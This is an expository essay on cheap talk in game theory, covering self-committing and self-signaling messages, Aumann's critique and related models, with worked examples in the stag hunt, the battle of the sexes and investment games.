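# Cheap talk as a coordination device: how non-binding messages change what self-interested agents do

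## The games, and what counts as cheap talk

Cheap talk is communication that is free to send, binds nobody, and gives a court or referee nothing to act on. Most everyday coordination relies on it, as when friends say where they will be at eight, or a negotiator says what she will do if the other side walks out. Game theorists usually study it in a simple setting where two agents talk, then choose their actions at the same moment without seeing each other's choice. Each wants the best result for themselves, and nobody can hold either of them to what they said. Game theorists study whether the talk changes what the agents do.

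The economists Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that non-binding messages from a self-interested speaker can be useful, but that being able to talk doesn't guarantee two people will settle on an outcome that suits them both. Explaining why requires a few terms.

### Three games

A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that represents everything the player cares about in that outcome, including fairness if the player cares about it.

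A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player gains by changing only their own. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) calls such a combination of strategies self-enforcing, because if it is recommended to the players, none of them has a reason to deviate. Van Damme is writing about games with no outside mechanism for enforcing agreements. Cheap talk has no such mechanism either, so the players need an agreement they would want to keep anyway.

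Farrell and Rabin use three small games that appear throughout this literature. In each table, the first number in a cell is the payoff to the player who picks the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who picks the column.

In the stag hunt, Artemis and Calliope each decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Catching a stag takes both of them. Either can catch rabbits alone, and does slightly better if the other isn't hunting rabbits too.

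| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis: stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis: rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Calliope hunts stag, Artemis earns 9 by joining her and 8 by hunting rabbits, so she should join. If Calliope hunts rabbits, Artemis earns 7 by doing the same and nothing by hunting stag. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt rabbits.

In the battle of the sexes, Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together but disagree about where.

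| | Chris: opera | Chris: fight |
|---|---|---|
| Pat: opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Pat: fight | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Pat is the boxing fan in the story that Farrell and Rabin quote, but Chris is in their table, which I follow here. Meeting at the opera is an equilibrium, and so is meeting at the fight. There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random. Pat goes to the opera with probability 2/3 and Chris with probability 1/3, which makes each of them indifferent between the two venues. They then meet only four times in nine, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, less than the 1 that either would get by meeting at the other's preferred venue.

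In the prisoner's dilemma, which Farrell and Rabin present as a joint enterprise, Susan and Roberto each choose how hard to work.

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Susan: high effort | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Susan: low effort | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Susan gains a point by slacking, whatever Roberto does. She gets 8 instead of 7 if he works hard, and 6 instead of 5 if he doesn't. Roberto faces the same payoffs. Low effort by both is therefore the only equilibrium, although each would get 7 instead of 6 if both worked hard.

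### The better equilibrium and the safer one

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In the stag hunt, this is the equilibrium in which everyone hunts the stag. But a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing, and the concept of risk dominance takes this risk into account. It comes from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who in 1988 published a general theory of how rational players might choose among equilibria.

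To apply it, work out what a player loses by leaving each equilibrium alone. Leaving the stag costs 9 − 8 = 1. Leaving the rabbits costs 7 − 0 = 7. By van Damme's formula, a hunter should go for the stag only if she thinks the other will do so with probability at least

7 / (1 + 7) = 7/8.

A hunter who is less than 87.5% confident that the other will hunt the stag does better on average by hunting rabbits. If he thinks the other is equally likely to do either, he expects 4.5 from the stag and 7.5 from rabbits. In a two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. Here that product is 49 for rabbits and 1 for the stag, so hunting rabbits is risk-dominant.

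These payoffs make for a severe stag hunt. In the version van Damme analyses, the threshold is 2/3. For a message to change a player's choice in an experiment, it has to raise the player's confidence that the other will hunt stag above the threshold.

Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority in deciding which equilibrium rational players should expect, but van Damme does not find their arguments fully convincing. One defence of the stag is that the players know they would talk each other into it if they could communicate, and so can reach it in silence. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, trace this defence to Thomas Schelling's work on tacit bargaining. The defence assumes that talk would work, which van Damme and Carlsson doubt. They illustrate their doubt with a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts the same bet and lose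 $90,000 if the stranger declines. To break even, you would need to be 90% sure that the stranger will accept. They suspect that many people would hesitate even after a conversation. Experiments can check this hunch, but it is enough to show that we need an argument for the claim that players who can talk will pick the better equilibrium.

Neither criterion helps Pat and Chris choose between the opera and the fight. No equilibrium is better for both of them, and the product of their losses is 2 at either event.

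### What the players must expect of each other

Both hunters know the payoffs, but neither can be sure what the other will do. Calliope will hunt stag only if she is at least 7/8 sure that Artemis will too. Artemis needs to be just as sure of Calliope, so Calliope has to consider what Artemis expects her to do, then what Artemis thinks Calliope expects, and so on.

Artemis and Calliope would each have a decisive reason to hunt stag if it were common knowledge between them that both will. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. When one student says it aloud, nobody learns anything new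 about the instructor, but everyone learns that the others know it too.

This seems like a very good reason to expect talk to help when it is believed, since people usually create common knowledge by speaking openly. The announcement in the classroom works because nobody doubts it. But when Artemis says "I'll hunt stag", it becomes common knowledge that she said so, not necessarily that she will do it. The layers of expectation build up only if Calliope has grounds for believing her.

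### What makes talk cheap

Farrell and Rabin define cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may affect what the listener believes. Sobel's lecture notes, *Cheap Talk* (2007), give a formal version in which each player's payoff depends on the facts and on what the listener does, but not on the message.

Adding cheap talk to the stag hunt therefore does not change the payoff table. If both hunters end up with rabbits, they get 7 each, whatever they said beforehand. The game gains an earlier stage in which one player speaks (one-way talk) or both do (two-way talk). Players then have new strategies in which their actions depend on the messages. For example, Calliope can now hunt stag if the other hunter says stag, and hunt rabbits otherwise.

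Several other ways of communicating resemble cheap talk but work differently. In costly signalling, which economists associate with Michael Spence, the signal is burdensome to send. An able worker gets a degree that a less able one would find too hard to get, so an employer can learn something about the worker from the degree. With verifiable information, the speaker can show evidence, so what she can say depends on what is true, whereas a cheap talker can say anything regardless of the truth.

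A contract or other binding commitment changes the payoffs, but a spoken promise of high effort leaves all four cells unchanged. Suppose Susan and Roberto could sign an enforceable agreement under which anyone who slacks pays a fine of 2. Slacking would then earn 6 rather than 8 against a hard worker, and 4 rather than 6 against another slacker, so high effort would be the better choice in both cases. Any fine above 1 would have the same effect.

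Cheap talk also differs from mediation. A mediator can hear each side in private and pass on only part of what it tells her, or toss a coin and use the result to recommend an action to each player. If everyone does best by following such linked recommendations, the plan is a correlated equilibrium. Players who simply talk have no mediator. The speaker also cannot commit in advance to a policy on what to disclose, and the listener cannot commit to a rule for responding (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT).

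With real speakers, it is harder to tell whether talk is cheap. If one prisoner threatens to kill the other for confessing, and the other believes it, the payoffs have changed and the talk is no longer cheap. A speaker's conscience can also change the payoffs. Sobel's notes include a model of "almost-cheap talk" in which lying slightly lowers the liar's payoff, and even a very small reduction can rule out some of the equilibria that pure cheap talk allows. An experimenter can make sure that lying costs no money, but it is much harder to control whether lying makes people uncomfortable. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should.

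### How free words can matter at all

Talk is cheap in the sense that it has no *direct* effect on payoffs, but listeners respond to it, and their responses affect everybody's payoffs. Farrell and Rabin therefore think sceptics misunderstand what it means for talk to be free when they ask what incentive anyone has to tell the truth.

In the stag hunt, Calliope starts out 60% confident that Artemis will hunt stag. This is below the 7/8 threshold, so she plans to hunt rabbits. Artemis then says she will hunt stag. Suppose this raises Calliope's confidence to 95%. Her best response is now to hunt stag, and if Artemis does as she said, both earn 9. Artemis's message affected the outcome only by changing Calliope's beliefs, since it bound neither player and left the payoffs unchanged.

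The conclusion depends on the assumption that Artemis's message makes Calliope more confident. Before believing the message, Calliope ought to ask why Artemis would want her to believe it, and the answer depends on how far their interests agree.

When only the speaker knows a fact, whether the listener can believe her depends on whether she would gain by lying. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a company called Rayco is hiring Sally for one of two jobs. It doesn't know whether her ability is high or low, and thinks the two equally likely. Rayco wants an able Sally in the demanding job and a less able one in the undemanding job. Sally wants the same, since the wrong job would bore her or wear her out. Rayco can therefore believe what she says about her ability, because a lie would only get her the wrong job. If the demanding job instead paid so well that Sally wanted it regardless of her ability,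 she would claim high ability either way, and Rayco would learn nothing from the claim.

Between these extremes lies the best-known result on the subject. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, put the speaker's private information on a continuous scale and let the speaker's interests differ somewhat from the listener's. They showed that in equilibrium the speaker reports, in effect, only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found errors in the proof and corrected them. The theorem itself was right.)

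If Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and she wants Rayco to think it is 0.05 higher than it is, the standard version of the model allows at most three distinct messages: "below 0.13", "between 0.13 and 0.47" and "above 0.47". Rayco takes each to mean the middle of its range. A Sally of ability 0.40 would like Rayco to believe 0.45. If she is honest, Rayco will estimate 0.30, which is 0.15 too low for her. The next message up would lead Rayco to estimate 0.73, which is 0.28 too high, so she stays honest. Vague messages remove the temptation to lie because they don't let her exaggerate by a small amount. As the gap between their interests widens, fewer distinct messages are possible, and once Sally wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no message tells Rayco anything about her ability.

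Agents who must act at the same moment mostly talk about what they are going to do. Sally's ability is fixed before she speaks, but Artemis chooses her quarry after speaking, taking into account what Calliope now believes. So a listener has to judge whether the speaker wants to be believed only when the plan is true (a self-signaling message) and whether, once believed, she would want to carry it out (a self-committing one).

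### Babbling

Cheap talk can fail to convey information even when the speaker has every reason to be honest. Suppose Rayco ignores whatever Sally says, and her words bear no relation to her ability. Sally gains nothing by changing what she says, because Rayco will ignore it, and Rayco gains nothing by listening, because her words carry no information about her ability. Since neither can do better by changing course alone, this is an equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling. Rayco always gives Sally the undemanding job, its best choice at even odds, even when she is able.

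The same reasoning works in every cheap-talk game because it doesn't depend on the payoffs. If the other players ignore messages, a player loses nothing by sending meaningless ones, and if the messages are meaningless, the others lose nothing by ignoring them. So any equilibrium of the game without messages is still an equilibrium when the players can talk. For example, Artemis and Calliope can talk and then both hunt rabbits, and each will be playing a best response.

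Farrell and Rabin regard babbling as absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. Formally, Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as Rayco understood the code. In practice, people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a motive to mislead. That seems right about people, but it is a claim about behavior that Farrell and Rabin support largely by introspection, and it doesn't follow from the mathematics of equilibrium. Agents that begin with no shared language have no ordinary meanings to start from. A proof that honest communication is *an* equilibrium therefore shows that talk can work, but we have to observe the agents to find out whether it does.

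### Three jobs for a message

In the stag hunt, the players can reach either equilibrium without talking, but a message could give them the confidence to reach the better one.

In the battle of the sexes, the players need to break a symmetry, because the payoffs in the table don't favour the opera over the fight. If only Pat may speak, and says "I'm going to the opera", Chris does best to go too, and Pat gets 2. If both speak at once and each names their own favourite, the symmetry remains.

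A message might also make new joint outcomes possible. In a footnote, Farrell and Rabin describe Pat and Chris each saying "odd" or "even" at the same moment. They go to the opera if the words match and to the fight if they differ. As long as each picks a word at random, neither can change the odds, and once the venue is settled neither wants to go elsewhere. They always meet, and each has an expected payoff of 1.5. Two silent players who randomise separately will sometimes miss each other. Farrell and Rabin doubt that real couples would behave this way, and expect each person to argue for their own favourite.

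When Susan and Roberto play the prisoner's dilemma once, messages should not change what they do. The game has one equilibrium, and low effort is the best reply to every belief that a message could create. That makes the game a useful check on the others. If messages raise effort there, the players must care about something besides the payoffs in the table, or must not see the game as the table describes it. Farrell and Rabin thought in 1996 that the evidence already suggested this, because people playing for moderate stakes seemed to act as if each wanted to cooperate provided that the other did. Such preferences would make the game a stag hunt.

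## Theory: when an announced intention is worth believing

Susan and Roberto want to eat together tonight in a small town with three good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Meeting at a good restaurant is worth 3 to each of them, and meeting at the station is worth 1. Anyone who eats alone gets 0 at a good restaurant and −2 at the station. As they get into separate cars, Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." This is a game of pure coordination, so neither player has any reason to mislead the other. Farrell and Rabin use it to work out what Roberto should ask himself before he believes her.

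Roberto can start by asking whether Susan would want him to believe her if she really were going to Eatery 2. She would, because otherwise she would eat alone. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want him to believe her, because he would turn up at the wrong place. Her message is therefore self-signaling, meaning that she wants him to believe it if and only if it is true.

Susan, unlike Sally, is talking about a choice she has not yet made, so Roberto must also check whether she would want to go to Eatery 2 if she thought he believed her. She would, because she would expect to find him there, and this makes her message self-committing. An announced action is self-committing exactly when the action and the listener's best response to it form a Nash equilibrium.

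Farrell and Rabin regard a message that passes both tests as highly credible. If it is common knowledge that people believe such messages, Susan only has to name a good restaurant and both of them get 3. Without a message, they could easily do worse. When Schelling asked people where they would meet someone in New York if they had forgotten to arrange a place, the most common answer was Grand Central Station. Susan and Roberto might also both go to the station because it is the obvious place, and get 1 each.

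### The tests in the other three games

In the battle of the sexes, Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together, but Pat prefers the opera and Chris prefers the fight. If Pat says, "I'm going to the opera," Chris has good reason to believe it. Pat wants Chris to go wherever Pat is going, so Pat has no reason to lie. And if Chris believes the message and goes to the opera, Pat will want to be there too. The message therefore passes both tests. Chris's "I'm going to the fight" also passes both, so if they speak at the same time, their messages can conflict and fail to coordinate them, even though each is credible on its own.

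In the prisoner's dilemma, Susan's promise of high effort fails both tests. She would like Roberto to work hard whatever she plans to do herself, since his effort is worth 2 points to her either way. And if he believed her, she would still do better by slacking.

In the stag hunt, Artemis says she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the message is self-committing. But if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and only 7 if Calliope also hunts rabbits. She wants Calliope to believe her even when she is lying, so the message is not self-signaling.

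| Game | Announcement | Self-committing? | Self-signaling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | "I'm off to Eatery 2" | Yes | Yes |
| Battle of the sexes | "I'm going to the opera" | Yes | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | "I'll put in high effort" | No | No |
| Stag hunt | "I'll hunt stag" | Yes | No |

Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, turn the tests into formulas. Write u(a, r) for the speaker's payoff when she takes action a and the listener responds with r, and R(a) for the listener's best response to a. Then:

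- an action a is self-committing if u(a, R(a)) > u(a′, R(a)) for every other action a′;
- a game is self-signaling if u(a, R(a)) > u(a, r) for every action a and every response r other than R(a).

The self-committing test varies the speaker's action and holds the listener's response fixed, while the self-signaling test does the reverse. Baliga and Morris apply self-signaling to the game as a whole, because whether a speaker wants the listener to believe one statement depends on how the listener would have interpreted the other possible statements.

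The tests give different answers only in the stag hunt, and economists still disagree about that game. Joseph Farrell argued in 1988 that listeners should believe a message if it is self-committing. On that view, one sentence from Artemis is enough to get both players to hunt stag.

### Aumann's argument

In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that rational players will not necessarily keep an agreement to play a Nash equilibrium. For the stag hunt, the argument goes as follows.

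1. Each hunter wants the other to hunt stag, whatever she does herself. Calliope's choice of stag is worth 9 points to Artemis if Artemis hunts stag, and 1 point if she hunts rabbits.
2. So Artemis will propose the stag whatever she intends to hunt.
3. So Calliope learns nothing about Artemis's intentions from the proposal.
4. So the proposal should not change what Calliope does.

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to play the better equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do". Harsanyi, who had given priority to payoff dominance in his work with Selten, wrote in 1995 that Aumann had convinced him to use risk dominance alone.

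If Calliope has confidence p that Artemis will hunt stag, she expects 9p from the stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from rabbits, so she should hunt stag only if p is above 7/8. Suppose she starts out 60% confident, as before, and an Artemis who intends to hunt stag always says so. Let r be the probability that an Artemis who intends to hunt rabbits also says "stag". By Bayes' rule, Calliope's confidence after hearing "stag" is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4r). If r is 1/5, her confidence is 88%, which is just enough. If r is 1/4, it is 86%, and she should hunt rabbits. Aumann's claim is that r is 1, which leaves her confidence at 60%. But a much lower rate of lying would make the message useless here, because she needs so much confidence to hunt stag.

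Artemis is most likely to lie if she doubts that Calliope will believe her. A lie gains her only one point and honesty could earn her 9, but she gets the 9 only if Calliope believes her. Suppose Artemis thinks Calliope will believe her with probability e, and will otherwise play safe and hunt rabbits. If Artemis says "stag" and hunts stag, she earns 9e on average. If she says "stag" and hunts rabbits, she earns 8e + 7(1 − e), or 7 + e. Hunting rabbits is better whenever e is below 7/8, and she still says "stag" because she earns 8 instead of 7 if Calliope believes her. Baliga and Morris describe this kind of speaker. For both to hunt stag, Calliope must be at least 7/8 sure that Artemis means what she says, and Artemis must be at least 7/8 sure that Calliope will believe her.

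### Has the speaker already decided?

Farrell heard the argument from Aumann before it was published, so his reply appeared two years before Aumann's chapter. In a passage that Charness quotes, Farrell says that the criticism is "compelling" if the speaker chooses her move before her message. If she speaks first and then decides, he says, "matters are rather unclear".

Suppose Artemis has already set out after rabbits. She can now influence only what Calliope hunts, and she gains a point if she persuades Calliope to hunt stag. Suppose instead that Artemis is undecided when she proposes the stag, and expects Calliope to believe her. She then gets 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting rabbits, so she will hunt stag. When Aumann says that she would propose the stag "whatever she intends", he assumes that she already intends something. If she forms her intention after speaking, and partly because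 of what she said, she had no plan to conceal when she spoke.

I don't think this settles the matter, because the undecided Artemis hunts stag only if she is confident that Calliope will believe her, which is the point in dispute. Also, Calliope hears the message but never sees the choice, so she is in the same position whichever came first. Artemis has the same four plans in either case: say "stag" or "rabbits", and hunt one or the other. Anyone who thinks the order matters has to add something to the standard theory.

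In the model in *Commitments, Intentions, Truth and Nash Equilibria* (Schlag and Vida, 2013), the listener believes the speaker whenever there is an equilibrium in which the speaker always tells the truth and the listener always believes her. Otherwise, the listener ignores everything she says. Such an equilibrium exists when Artemis speaks before choosing, because both want to hunt stag if Calliope believes "stag", and both want to hunt rabbits if she believes "rabbits". Artemis therefore says "stag" and gets 9. No such equilibrium exists when Artemis chooses before speaking, because if she has chosen rabbits, she would rather say "stag". Calliope then ignores her, and both of the original equilibria remain possible.

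This fits Farrell's intuition, and Charness found in an experiment with students that the order of talking and choosing mattered. But Schlag and Vida get the result by assuming that listeners believe whatever they consistently can, which Aumann would probably not accept. Talking before choosing is also not always better. Schlag and Vida construct another game in which the players have three actions each and their interests coincide. Talk about choices already made leads to the best outcome in that game, while talk about intentions may not.

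### Does the argument describe what people do?

Farrell and Rabin say that they "see the force of Aumann's argument" but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to bring the hunters to the stag. They point out that the same reasoning applies to price-fixing. Imagine that two firms have been competing, and one says to the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Farrell and Rabin take this as a proposal that both hold back until one of them cheats, and then return to competing. If the firms care enough about future profits, the proposal is self-committing. It is not self-signaling, because a firm that plans to cheat also wants its rival to hold back. By Aumann's reasoning, such invitations should be harmless, yet antitrust law disapproves of them, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense are generally on the side of the law. (An invitation would become self-signaling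 if cheating led to a punishment sufficiently worse than never having colluded.)

This gives us a reason to doubt the conclusion, but it doesn't show where the argument goes wrong. The error may be in the last step, from "Calliope learns nothing about Artemis" to "Calliope acts as she would have in silence". Suppose Artemis says "stag" and hunts stag, while Calliope hunts stag if she hears "stag" and rabbits if she hears anything else. Neither can gain by changing her strategy alone. Artemis would get 8 by saying "stag" and hunting rabbits, and at most 7 by saying anything else.

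Artemis always says the same thing here, so Calliope can't learn from her message whether she is sincere. The message may still draw both hunters' attention to one of the two equilibria, much as the station stands out to people who have forgotten to arrange a meeting place. If each then expects the other to play that equilibrium, the message has changed what they do.

However, there is also an equilibrium in which Artemis says "stag" and both hunt rabbits. An uninformative message *could* coordinate the hunters, but Calliope so far has no reason to be 7/8 sure that it has. Charness considers both Aumann's view and its rival internally consistent, and treats the choice between them as a question about behaviour.

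### Baliga and Morris: a speaker who might not cooperate

The argument is also awkward because it relies on an Artemis who says "stag" and hunts rabbits, when no such person exists in an equilibrium where both hunt stag. Baliga and Morris allow for such a person by giving the speaker private information, so there is some chance she is someone who will never cooperate.

In their example, two firms decide whether to invest. Investing costs 90, and each investor gets back 100 if both invest and nothing otherwise. A firm also receives a spillover, x, whenever the *other* firm invests. The spillover might be positive if the firms sell to the same town, because investment raises local demand. It might be negative if they do business together and one firm's software upgrade causes trouble for the other.

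| | Firm 2: invest | Firm 2: don't |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: invest | 10 + x, 10 + x | −90, x |
| Firm 1: don't | x, −90 | 0, 0 |

A firm receives the spillover x whether or not it invests, so x does not affect its choice. It should invest only if it is at least 90% sure that the other firm will. When x is positive, the game is a stag hunt, and "I will invest" is self-committing but not self-signaling.

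Now suppose that Firm 1's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and that only Firm 1 knows which. Firm 1 will never invest at a cost of 110, so Firm 2, whose cost is known to be 90, can be at most 80% sure that Firm 1 will invest. Firm 2's expected gain from investing rather than staying out is therefore at most (4/5 × 10) − (1/5 × 90) = −10, so without talk neither firm invests.

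Baliga and Morris then let Firm 1 send a message. If x is −1, there is an equilibrium in which Firm 1 truthfully reports its cost, and both firms invest when that cost is low. A high-cost Firm 1 doesn't pretend to have low costs, because it would lose 1 if Firm 2 invested. If x is +1, it would gain 1 by pretending. Both types of Firm 1 would then claim low costs, Firm 2 would learn nothing, and neither firm would invest in any equilibrium. Raising x from −1 to +1 therefore prevents joint investment, even though it increases each firm's payoff from investing together from 9 to 11. This happens because the change in x gives the high-cost firm a reason to lie.

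Two general results cover games in which only one player has private information and only that player speaks. The positive result gives conditions under which there is an equilibrium where the speaker tells the truth and the players then coordinate. The game must be self-signaling for every kind of speaker. Each kind must also want to play the equilibrium that follows from telling the truth, and must prefer it to any outcome she could get by committing to a different action.

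This last requirement matters even when a firm gains nothing by lying about its plans. Suppose x is −11 for a low-cost Firm 1, so that it loses 1 if both firms invest. It would rather keep the old software, while Firm 2 still prefers joint investment. The game is self-signaling, but the low-cost Firm 1 will claim to have high costs so that nobody invests.

The negative result comes closest to Aumann's. Suppose the listener has only two actions, and every kind of speaker wants the listener to take the same one, whatever she plans to do herself. Then no message changes the listener's behaviour in any equilibrium. If one message made the listener more likely to take the action speakers want than another message did, every speaker would send the first and nobody would send the second.

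Baliga and Morris show that this result breaks down easily. If the listener has three actions, speakers can convey some information even when they all rank those actions in the same order, but such communication is fragile. Letting both firms talk can also restore communication. In one example with x = 1, each firm's cost is 10 with probability 1/2, 90 with probability 1/3 and 110 with probability 1/6. Firms with a cost of 90 send one message, and the rest send another. Firms with a cost of 10 invest if the two messages match, and those with a cost of 90 invest only if both firms sent the message for 90.

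No firm wants to switch messages, because firms with different costs want different things from the conversation. The firm with a cost of 110 will not invest, so it only wants the highest overall chance that its partner will, which is 1/2 with its own message and 1/3 with the other. The firm with a cost of 90 needs to be nearly certain of its partner before it can risk investing, so it prefers the message that produces a match less often but guarantees investment when it does. Talk therefore conveys information even though every firm wants its partner to invest.

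Artemis and Calliope each know that the other would rather share a stag than do anything else. Baliga and Morris's result applies to a different situation, in which the listener has good reason to fear that the speaker will not cooperate on any terms. The result also depends on how likely such a speaker is. If the chance of high costs were below 1/10, Firm 2 could rationally invest without receiving a message, and joint investment would again be possible when x is positive, although talk would play no part in it. Baliga and Morris say that, where nobody has private information, evolutionary models and experiments seem to favour Farrell's test over Aumann's.

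### Why words have to mean something

Even when x is −1, truth-telling is not the only equilibrium. Firm 2 can also ignore whatever Firm 1 says, as Rayco could ignore Sally. Farrell and Rabin rule out this kind of babbling with the rich-language assumption, under which the players share a language that lets the speaker express what she wants to say and the listener understand it. Calliope may think Artemis is lying when she says "I'll hunt stag," but she will understand what the message means.

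This doesn't assume that people communicate as much as they can, as Farrell and Rabin show with another story about Sally. She knows which of two jobs needs doing, but Rayco doesn't. If Rayco hires her for the right job, she gets 2 and Rayco gets 5. If it hires her for the wrong one, she gets 1 and Rayco loses 2. If it hires her as a manager who decides for herself, each of them gets 3. In one equilibrium, Sally reveals the right job and gets 2.

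But she would do better to say, "I won't tell you." Guessing between the jobs would then give Rayco an average payoff of 1.5, so it would rather make her a manager. The revealing equilibrium holds only if Rayco interprets every possible remark, including "la di dah", as naming one of the jobs. The rich-language assumption lets Rayco understand a refusal to answer, so it rules out full disclosure here, whereas it rules out babbling in the original hiring story.

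*Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) explains why game theory can't drop the assumption and exclude babbling by reasoning about incentives alone. In the standard model, a listener who may hear either "stag" or "rabbits" has four strategies: always hunt stag, always hunt rabbits, take the words literally, or take them to mean the opposite. Swapping the two words leaves this list unchanged, and nothing in the payoffs connects the word "stag" to stags. If Calliope ignores both words, even a sincere Artemis can't persuade her by choosing her words more carefully, because no word in the model conveys more sincerity than another. The methods economists use to narrow down equilibria in costly signalling don't help either, since every message costs the same.

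Lo supplies the missing connection by assuming that the listener may ignore the speaker's words or follow them but never inverts them, and that both players know this. That alone doesn't exclude babbling, because a listener may still ignore everything. Lo notes in the published version that every equilibrium outcome of the original game remains one under this restriction.

The rest of the argument assumes that a careful player avoids weakly dominated strategies. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. Lo deletes the dominated strategies, then deletes any that have become dominated as a result, and so on.

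In the battle of the sexes with only Pat speaking, this takes three rounds:

1. If Pat is going to the fight, saying "fight" can only help, because if the words have any effect on Chris, it will be the effect Pat wants. The same holds for saying "opera" and going to the opera. That removes Pat's dishonest plans.
2. Since Pat's remaining plans are honest, Chris does best to take the words literally.
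3. Pat knows this, says "opera", goes there and gets 2.

Babbling has disappeared, and the speaker gets their favourite equilibrium.

In the stag hunt, the process stops after one round. Whatever Artemis plans to hunt, saying "stag" can only help her, so we delete both of her plans that involve saying "rabbits". She might still say "stag" and hunt either animal. Calliope therefore learns nothing from the message and may reasonably hunt either animal too, so we can't delete any more plans. The same problem arises in Lo's own example, an investment game with milder payoffs, in which a player needs to be only 50% sure that the other will invest before investing. So the difficulty isn't just that hunting stag is risky.

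Lo proves both results for finite games in which one player speaks, nobody has private information, and each action has a single best response. If the game is self-signaling and every action is self-committing, every outcome that survives the deletions gives the speaker the highest payoff she could have got by binding herself to an action in advance. If every action is self-committing but the speaker's ranking of the listener's actions doesn't depend on her own action, every combination of actions survives. Unlike Baliga and Morris's negative result, this second result holds however many actions the listener has.

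Lo takes the second result as support for Aumann, and it does support his claim that a self-committing message is not enough to *guarantee* coordination. But it doesn't establish Aumann's conclusion that talk should not change play. The outcome in which both hunt stag survives along with all the others, so Calliope may still be swayed by what she hears.

For games with more than two actions, Lo assumes a language rich enough for increasingly specific instructions. In Lo's example, each member of a couple can go to the opera, go to a club or stay at home. If both stay at home, each gets 1. If both go out, one wants to end up in the same place and the other doesn't. Whoever gets their wish gets 4, and the other gets 2. The speaker says, "Definitely go out tonight. And go to the opera." The listener has good reason to follow the first sentence, since both gain from going out, but no reason to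 trust the second, since their preferences about meeting conflict. Both go out, and each gets at least 2.

All of this assumes that the players know they share a language. Blume and Board (2013), in *Language Barriers*, drop that assumption and let each player be unsure which messages the other can use and understand. They find that people with common interests can generally still communicate, but sometimes very badly, even when it is common knowledge that everyone's command of the language is adequate. A listener may be unable to tell whether the speaker chose a word because it fitted the facts or because she didn't have a better one. Blume (2022), in *Meaning in Communication Games*, offers a way to model how far players share a language, starting from an existing language and working out how a speaker would use it strategically. Evolutionary models instead try to explain where the language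 came from.

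## Theory: what talk can add, and where it stops

Pat and Chris share a language and have good reason to believe each other, but they can still fail to meet if Pat says "opera" and Chris says "fight". If Pat alone could speak, Chris would go along to the opera. One-way talk also resolved this conflict best in the laboratory experiments reported in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and colleagues, 1989). When both speak and neither is in charge, the value of talking depends on what they do after contradicting each other.

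### Arguing over the venue

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, analyzes this problem for firms considering entering a market with room for only one. The same model applies to Pat and Chris. They simultaneously announce where they intend to go. If they name the same venue, they believe each other and go there. If they name different venues, they ignore the announcements and, unless they can talk again, choose at random as they would have without talking, which gives each an expected payoff of 2/3.

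Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, spells out one further assumption, which is that both players use the same strategy. Nothing in the game marks out either of them as the one who should give way, so each names their own favourite with the same probability, q. Pat's expected payoffs are then:

- from saying "opera": 2(1 − q) + (2/3)q
- from saying "fight": q + (2/3)(1 − q)

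Suppose Chris says "fight" with probability q and "opera" otherwise. If Pat says "opera", the announcements match with probability 1 − q, in which case Pat gets 2. If Pat says "fight", they match with probability q, in which case Pat gets 1. When the announcements differ, Pat's expected payoff is 2/3. Pat is willing to randomise only if both announcements give the same expected payoff, so q must be 4/5. Each player's expected payoff is then 14/15, or about 0.93.

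One round of talk helps a good deal, even though the two players' messages agree only 32% of the time. In 64% of cases both players insist on their favourite outcome, and in the other 4% both give way, so their messages still conflict.

Now add an earlier round. A contradiction in that round costs less, because it leads to another conversation worth 14/15 instead of a silent choice worth 2/3. Repeating the calculation gives these results:

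| Rounds of talk | Chance that each insists in the opening round | Expected payoff for each | Chance that they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2/3 | 44.4% |
| 1 | 4/5 | 14/15 | 62.2% |
| 2 | 16/17 | 254/255 | 66.4% |
| 3 | 256/257 | 65,534/65,535 | 66.7% |

Extra rounds of talk make both Pat and Chris more stubborn at the start. As the number of rounds grows, their chance of meeting approaches only two in three, and each player's payoff approaches 1, which is no more than Pat would get by agreeing at the outset to go to the fight.

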